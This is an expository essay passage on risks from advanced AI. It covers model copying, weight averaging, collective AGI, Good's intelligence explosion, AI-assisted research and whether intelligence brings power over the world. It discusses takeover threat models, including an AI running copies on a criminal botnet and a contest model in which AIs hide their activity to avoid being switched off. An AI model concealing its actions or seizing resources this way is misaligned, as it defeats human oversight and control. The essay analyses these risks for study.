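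The number of copies depends on the available hardware, and developers of a new model have plenty. Ngo notes that running a copy takes far less computing power than training. By a common rule of thumb, training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as writing one. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion pieces of text in 100 days, the same computers could then write 30 trillion pieces in the same time, or about 3.5 million a second. That is enough for about 35,000 copies, each writing 100 pieces a second. The real number would be smaller, because chips work less efficiently when a model writes one piece at a time.

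An AI that had to find its own hardware would have a harder time. Sotala estimated how many copies it could run on a *botnet*, a network of computers that criminals have secretly taken over. The largest botnet in his sources had 350,000 computers. Assuming that future home computers would be 100 times as powerful as those of 2012 and that a mind would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, he calculated that it could run 12,000 copies. With Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it could run only 120. Each of those copies would also have to run across thousands of home computers with slow connections between them, and Amdahl's law would sharply limit the speed it gained from using so many.

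### How copies share what they learn

Copies of a neural network can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, which people cannot do. Suppose two copies both have a weight of 0.50. One reads a chemistry book and calculates that the weight should rise by 0.06, and the other reads a novel and calculates that it should fall by 0.02. If both raise it by the average, 0.02, their weights stay identical, and each learns a little from the book the other read. This works because the copies started out identical. Averaging the weights of two networks that had learned separately would usually produce a network that doesn't work, since the same weight could have a different function in each.

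Hinton contrasts this with conversation, where he estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. A speaker who says one sentence every five seconds conveys 20 bits a second, and would have to talk continuously for about 1,600 years to convey a trillion bits. Networks with a trillion weights exchange at least that much each time they average their changes.

His figure for people agrees fairly well with measurements. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people typing, moving, perceiving or remembering all handle information at around 10 bits a second. They counted only information that affects the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard she presses it. A very fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit because the text is fairly predictable,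 so she produces about 10 bits a second.

Hinton put the advantage of digital minds at "billions of times" in the interview and "millions of times" in an abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, both from June 2025. Neither number measures knowledge. A trillion weights can all change slightly without the network learning anything significant, and two copies that read the same book exchange just as many bits as two that read different ones. A 100-bit sentence can also have a large effect because the listener already knows so much. For example, "The bridge is closed" may change a driver's whole route.

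The advantage is still very large in training, which is where developers use it. If one copy could learn from 1,000 words a second, it would take about 32 years to get through a trillion words. A thousand copies that kept averaging their changes could do it in 12 days. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots know so much more than any person. But when a thousand copies start from the same weights and average their changes, they take one well-informed step rather than a thousand steps, so improvements that have to build on each other still come one after another.

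Because the weights of most models stay fixed after release, copies at work do not pool what they learn in this way. A developer may train the next version on records of their work, but that takes time, and customers may not allow it. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that updated each other every hour, so that all of them knew whatever any of them had found out. The design of neural networks does not rule this out, but it would require continual learning, which current systems lack.

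He and Sotala also expected digital minds to swap individual skills as files. Developers can partly do this by training a small set of extra weights for one job and attaching it to other copies of the same model. Extracting an existing skill from a network is much harder, because the same weights serve many skills.

### Teams of copies

Ngo expects superintelligence to arrive, by default, as a *collective AGI*, a large group of copies that split a hard problem into parts and work on them together. Human civilisation grew out of our ability to learn from each other, and he sees no reason to think people have reached the limit of that ability.

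Developers now build teams of this kind on a small scale. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, the company's agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Such agents mostly cooperate through messages and shared files, as office workers do. They read and write much faster than office workers, but they have to put what they know into words, so Hinton's figure of a trillion bits does not apply to them.

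A group of copies might also avoid the conflicts of interest that divide human groups. The economist Mancur Olson showed in 1965 why large groups of self-interested people often fail to achieve even goals they all share. Each member's effort makes little difference to the result, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Bostrom's "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, would not have this problem.

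That last condition matters because identical weights do not guarantee a common goal. Two copies of a model will bargain against each other if one is told to buy a house for as little as possible and the other to sell it for as much as possible. If a mind's goal is its own survival, each copy will want itself to survive, and the copies will be rivals when there is only enough hardware for one. Copies cooperate reliably when they want the same state of the world, such as one with more paperclips, and don't mind which of them brings it about.

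Copies also share their mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss one fault in ten, all three will miss the same fault only once in a thousand cases. Three copies of one reviewer may all miss it once in ten, because whatever misleads one misleads the others. An attacker who finds words that trick one copy can expect to trick all of them. People who want to control a large group of copies could use this weakness, which a human organisation of the same size would not have.

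James Bach has objected that none of this is new, since companies, governments and universities are already more powerful than any individual, and AGI would only give them more power. Sotala answers that organisations can add people but can't make them think faster, that they become less efficient as they grow, and that small groups inside them turn them to their own ends. He is right about speed. His point about efficiency is less certain, because nobody has yet run a team of AIs as large as a government for long enough to see whether it avoids the same problems.

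### Editing a mind

A surgeon can't add neurons to one part of a healthy person's brain to see whether that person becomes better at music, but experiments like this are easy with software. Sotala describes a mind that makes thousands of copies of itself, changes each in a different way, tests them at length, and deletes those that are no better.

Improving algorithms can speed up computation more than improving hardware. Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a further factor of 43,000.

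Bostrom and Sotala also imagine new mental faculties. People see effortlessly because a large part of the brain specialises in vision. We recognise a blue cup in yellow or red light, though the light that reaches the eye is quite different. Programmers have to work out slowly that two pieces of code which look nothing alike do the same thing, but a mind with similarly specialised machinery for computer programs might see it at a glance.

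Sotala also hoped that AI would not have to inherit human errors of reasoning. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Asked how much a company will grow in five years, for example, they may report how fast it has grown so far. He thought an AGI might never have such habits. But language models learn from human writing, and Kelly and colleagues found that they sometimes make a similar mistake.

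Sotala acknowledged that most of these benefits depend on how easy minds are to understand and modify, and neural networks have turned out to be hard to edit. Ngo thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to improve itself by changing its weights directly, which he compares to making a person cleverer by brain surgery. One reader of his essay replied that an AI could at least inspect all of its weights, while neuroscientists can measure only a little of what happens in a living brain. So far, though, tracing how a model adds two numbers has taken researchers a lot of work.

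Editing can also go wrong without the mind objecting. Sotala gives the example of an upload that can't bear the death of its friends, deletes its grief by making itself believe they are alive, and afterwards sees nothing to repair.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good thought that machines designing better machines would matter more than all other kinds of editing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile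 enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out as a series of premises to find where it might fail. The most important is the *proportionality thesis*, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it. After 49 generations, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no generation will be more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Good's argument alone doesn't establish which case is closer to the truth.

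Chalmers finds some support for proportionality in human history. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small on any broad scale, yet Turing could help to invent the computer when an average person could not. The example is suggestive, but Turing's ideas were new, and later inventors may find that the easiest discoveries have already been made.

Calling a machine "100 times as intelligent" assumes a single scale of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel give good reasons to doubt. Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need one. It needs only a self-improving ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as skill at science or war. An explosion in programming ability would then increase those other abilities too. If the link were weak, machines would become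 far better at programming but improve little at anything else.

He also separates Good's idea from a *speed explosion*, in which machines get faster but no smarter. Suppose designers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, and the time needed to manufacture chips would slow the process long before that. If building each new generation of chips also takes six months, ten generations need just under four years of design and five years of construction, and each generation arrives at least six months after the last.

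Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will decide to stop building more intelligent machines. A machine that cared about its goals would have a reason to hesitate, since its successor might not share them.

### AIs that train their successors

Ngo updates Good's argument by describing *recursive improvement* as a process in which AIs contribute to AI research, which leads to better AIs that contribute more. People can take part for a long time, doing a shrinking share of the work. This differs from the single AI rewriting its own code that earlier writers often pictured, because most of a modern system's ability comes from training. To improve itself, an AI would therefore redesign its architecture or training and then go through training again. Because copying is so easy, it makes little difference whether we call the result the same AI or a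 new one.

This makes a sudden leap within hours less likely, because training a large model takes a lot of computation however quickly someone thinks of the improvement. Ngo sees another reason for optimism. To be sure that its goals would survive retraining, an AI would have to solve many of the problems that safety researchers are working on now, so people might solve them first. One reader objected that wanting to solve a problem doesn't make anyone able to solve it, and another that an AI might not care whether its goals changed. The second objection is more troubling, because an AI that didn't care would go ahead with retraining without solving those problems.

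AI already does a large part of the work at the companies that build it. Stan reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's production code (*Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*). Favaro and Clark say the company's engineers now deliver eight times as much code each quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. They also cite CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and almost always 15 months later.

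Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, because some of the code may be longer than it needs to be and writing code is only part of research. If coding used to take half of a team's time and now goes eight times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast, according to Amdahl's law. No further improvement in coding could make the project more than twice as fast, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before.

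Part of that other half is judgment. Favaro and Clark write that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and that engineers now give it a goal without having to supply the method. People still choose the goals. METR's staff ran into the same limit when they found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. Another part is computing power. Testing an idea requires training a model, and a thousand AI researchers with a thousand ideas would have to wait for the same chips. They might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, but they would still have to wait.

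Favaro and Clark say that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its successor by itself, has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic sells AI and benefits from seeming close to such a breakthrough, but Favaro and Clark also warn that it could increase the risk of losing control, which a company would not normally advertise. Recursive improvement has already begun by Ngo's looser definition, since models write much of the code that developers use to make better models. How fast it goes depends on whether AI takes over choosing experiments, as it has taken over writing much of the code, and on how many experiments the available chips can run.

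## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Even an AI that could design its own successors would be dangerous only if its intelligence gave it power over the world. The usual argument that it would compares people with other apes. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees none. Stuart Russell calls the same idea the *gorilla problem*. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes him as saying that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have to live with the result.

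### The argument from human dominance

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets the comparison out as premises:

1. Humans control the world, and can drive other animals extinct, mainly because of their superior mental abilities.
2. If another "species" had mental abilities superior to ours, humans would lose control of the future.
3. AI will become such a species.

The second premise generalises from a single case, since only one species has ever dominated the planet. It also assumes that the newcomers' goals would conflict with ours, which the orthogonality thesis allows but does not establish. Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, likes the argument but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

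Intelligence doesn't always bring control. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but controls nothing. Control seems to depend on the ability to keep finding new ways to change one's surroundings, which people have and elephants and calculators mostly lack.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) doubts that general intelligence is good for the species that has it, because *Homo sapiens* has existed only briefly. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is only suggestive. How long a species lasts is also a poor measure of its power. A species that took over the planet and then wiped itself out within a few centuries would have been very dangerous to all the others.

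### What people can do without their culture

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) pose a more serious challenge to the first premise. They accept that the average person is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and at reasoning about causes. But they don't think this explains how people came to live almost everywhere on Earth, because nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in a place like the Arctic.

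In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out with two ships to find the North West Passage, carrying a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the expedition at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Inuit have lived in the region for at least 700 years, according to Boyd's article *Culture*, and the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". To get that fat in winter, Franklin's men would have had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, work out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, and wait motionless in the dark with a harpoon, sometimes for hours. Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He learned from the local Netsilik Inuit how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

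The comparison is a little unfair to Franklin, because 129 men need far more food than a small Inuit band, and lead from their tins may have weakened them. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better example. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools but could not recreate them, so they did without them for about 40 years. When Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced them, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately and their population grew.

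A simple model shows why passing knowledge on can matter more than cleverness. Suppose each generation invents *a* new techniques and hands down a fraction *r* of everything the last one knew. The total then settles at

a / (1 − r)

How much a group knows can depend more on how well it passes on knowledge than on how inventive it is. A group that invents 10 techniques per generation and passes on half of what it knows levels off at 20 techniques. Doubling its inventiveness would raise the total to 40, but passing on 99 per cent without becoming more inventive would raise it to 1,000. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) credits language and active teaching with making human copying accurate enough for knowledge to build up. According to Richerson and Boyd's *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (2020), the apes from which humans evolved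 were already highly intelligent but depended only moderately on culture.

But learning from others is itself a mental ability. A chimpanzee raised in a human home absorbs little of the culture around it. So the cultural explanation changes which mental abilities we credit for human power, but it doesn't show that the power came from something other than people's minds.

### From one genius to a group

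Culture does count against the idea that a single brilliant machine, cut off from everyone else's knowledge, would soon be powerful, because it would be in much the same position as Franklin's crew. But language models start with a large part of what humanity has written down, and copying a model's weights passes on everything in them. In the model above, *r* is then 1, and knowledge never stops growing. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) treats culture as a way for humans to get around their inability to copy information directly from one brain to another. Machines that can copy information directly may not need to be taught.

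In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo accepts the cultural explanation and applies it to AI. Chimpanzees lost out to millions of people who learned from each other, since no single human was clever enough to threaten them. He therefore thinks we should look at what a large group of AIs could do together. Such a group might pursue goals less single-mindedly than one equally capable AI, because its members could want different things. People could also limit messages between them. But competition inside the group might make it more dangerous, just as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

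The argument can be saved by applying it to groups instead of individuals, but the comparison with chimpanzees then supports it less well. Chimpanzees had almost no culture to set against ours, whereas people would have all their own knowledge, institutions and machines to use against AIs. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds the evidence consistent with the view that the intelligence of human civilisation lies in how people pass on knowledge, not in individual minds. If so, outthinking any one person isn't enough to outdo humanity, and the gap between AIs and people would probably be much smaller at first than the gap between people and apes. It would widen if AIs made discoveries faster than people could understand them, or kept their discoveries secret.

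### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of human history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate, so the difference must lie in knowledge and tools. They regard AI as another tool, so they see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

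Narayanan and Kapoor admit that chess is an exception, because a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests. They think few important tasks are like that. Where people are too slow, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

The weakness in this argument is that AI agents, unlike earlier tools such as telescopes, choose what to do. If an agent's owner can't improve on its choices, the owner's only power is to veto them. That hardly matters while the agent's goals match the owner's, but if they don't, the owner can't count on benefiting from what the two can do together.

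Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can keep a capable system from becoming a powerful one. They expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, and propose giving each AI access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They also expect people to adopt AI slowly. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work done in them. This is probably the best argument that intelligence will not quickly lead to control. But their analysis leaves out military AI, and fear of losing a war is one of the strongest reasons to give a machine power quickly.

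Kraus adds that a superintelligence might face billions of other capable AI agents, some of which could help people stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, so the agents might cooperate with each other instead. Kraus thinks even imperfect control over the agents might prevent such cooperation.

### Problems that are hard for any mind

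Keith Adams, who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR, thinks the debate uses the wrong concept. In *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence, so nobody can prove what a superintelligence could do, whereas computer scientists can prove a lot about how hard a problem is. His claim that no such concept exists is too strong, since Leike and Hutter proved theorems about Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, though the theorems mostly showed that the measure depends on an arbitrary choice of language. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the complaint about definitions by pointing out that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry.

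Suppose a salesman wants to visit 20 cities and return to the first. He can choose among 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, routes. Anyone can check that a proposed route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres by adding up the distances, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds such a route if there is one. Computer scientists call this problem *NP-complete*. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would give efficient methods for all the others. Nearly every expert believes that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

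More computing power helps little with such problems. If the best method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, a computer a million times as fast can handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Adams concludes that hard problems would limit a superintelligence just as they limit people, and that engineers could use them to build barriers, as cryptographers already do.

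But these results apply to finding exact answers in the worst cases. In 1976 Nicos Christofides published a fast method that always finds a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided that a detour through another city never saves distance. No computer can play chess perfectly, yet chess programs beat every human. Computational hardness limits both sides of a contest, but one side can still be much better than the other. And an attacker who cannot break a code may still be able to steal the key or deceive the person who holds it.

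### An exact limit and the method that reached it

Mathematicians can sometimes say exactly where a limit lies. A *matrix* is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or eight when n is two. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum for the two-by-two case, but found a way to do it with seven. A large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix of blocks, and his method can be used again to multiply the blocks. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n^2.81.

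By 2026 researchers had lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.371339. The only known lower limit was 2, since the answer contains n² numbers, and mathematicians often conjectured that 2 was the true value (Alman and Li, 2026). *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in a list of open problems dated August 2026, records that even broad generalisations of the leading method could not get below about 2.3078.

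In late September OpenAI reported that AI had brought the exponent below 2.258, and on 2 October it released an AI-generated proof that reached 9/4, or 2.25. By the end of the month, Pass (2026) had constructed an explicit algorithm for it in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, so the discovery soon became part of human mathematics. On 24 November OpenAI released a second proof, showing that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI's paper also states that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n. The table gives n raised to each exponent when n is 10,000, ignoring constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice.

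| Exponent | Where it comes from | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Schoolbook method | 1,000 billion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 170 billion |
| 2.371 | Record in August 2026 | 3.1 billion |
| 2.25 | Exact limit, from OpenAI's November 2026 proof | 1 billion |
| 2 | Earlier conjecture | 0.1 billion |

This is the kind of limit Adams has in mind. Because the exponent is exactly 9/4, no future AI can lower it, however intelligent it is, and decades of human work had left room for only about a threefold improvement at this size. Maier expects no effect on practical computing. But the experts had guessed wrongly where the limit was. The barrier at 2.3078 applied only to one family of methods, and a new method got past it within two months of the August entry. So the failure of known methods is weak evidence that AI cannot do something. Showing that it cannot requires a proof that covers every possible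 method, and such proofs are rare.

### Chaos and chance

In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks involve so much unavoidable error that trained people are already near the limit. They also point out that existing tests of persuasion involve only small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, and so are weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into something dangerous.

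Both predictions can be tested. But chance setting a limit doesn't show that people have reached it. In Tversky and Edwards's card-guessing experiment, chance limited the best possible score, and people still fell well short of it. Steering also needs less foresight than prediction does. A pilot who can't forecast gusts can still land safely by correcting the plane's course after each one.

### Slow experiments and diminishing returns

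The need for experiments is a more practical obstacle, and it is already affecting research done with AI. The 637 scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half also said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had made some stages of research easier, and the delays had moved to later ones. Codreanu told Gamble that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. Even so, 98 per cent of the ChatGPT users surveyed for *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages were for reading and writing.

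The obstacle is much smaller in mathematics, where checking a result takes almost no time or money. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly contrast AlphaZero, which learned its games in hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe.

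Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, but not to zero. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 molecules blocks a virus, and a test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 months on average, or 42 years. A cleverer scientist numbers the molecules in binary, which takes ten digits, and makes ten mixtures. The first contains every molecule whose number has a 1 as its first digit, the second every molecule with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the right molecule's number, so if she tests all ten mixtures at once, she can identify the molecule in a month. Nobody could guarantee success with five tests, because five yes-or-no results can distinguish only 32 possibilities, and each test would still take a month however clever the scientist was.

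According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they expect a superintelligence to learn more from existing data, use simulations, and aim its first experiments at making laboratories faster. In the example, if existing data had already ruled out all but 32 molecules, five tests would be enough. Kraus accepts that the gains could be very large, but doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could easily invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories.

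Research may also bring diminishing returns. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites findings that scientific output doubles every nine years while its returns grow logarithmically, which would mean that each doubling adds the same amount of progress. A thousandfold increase in output is about ten doublings, so it would bring about 90 years of progress at the present rate, if laboratories could keep up. That falls well short of an intelligence explosion, but an opponent with a 90-year lead would still be hard to resist. In the 90 years before 1945, navies went from mostly wooden warships to aircraft carriers, and the United States built the atomic bomb.

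### How large an advantage is enough

Nearly all of these limits apply to people as well as to machines, so the risk argument depends on how far AI gets ahead of people and not on how close it gets to perfection. The advantage it needs also depends on what the AI starts with. Imagine that people and a group of AIs compete repeatedly, each time for 1 per cent of the world's resources, until one side has everything. If the AIs win each contest with probability p and start with k per cent, their chance of winning everything is

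(1 − xᵏ) / (1 − x¹⁰⁰), where x = (1 − p)/p

When p is exactly one half, the formula doesn't apply and the chance is simply k per cent.

| AIs' chance in each contest | If they start with 1 per cent | If they start with 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 55 per cent | 18 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 57 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |

An advantage far smaller than ours over chimpanzees would therefore be enough for the AIs to win overall, as long as the contests continued and the AIs had enough resources to survive some early losses. The weakest part of the model is its assumption that the contests continue. People who noticed they were losing could switch the AIs off or stop dealing with them, so the AIs would have to conceal what they were doing or be too useful to give up. The AIs would also have to act as one side, which they might not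 do if their goals differed.

People may hand resources to AIs without a contest. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that if someone has to approve every decision an AI makes, much of the benefit of automation disappears. The reviewer then tends to approve everything without looking, or a less careful competitor wins the business. They expect the mistakes of poorly controlled AI to discourage such lax oversight. That is plausible while the mistakes are frequent and visible, but the discouragement will weaken as AI becomes more reliable. In the model, AIs that start with no resources never win, however capable they are, but every company that gives its AI a larger budget or wider access raises k.
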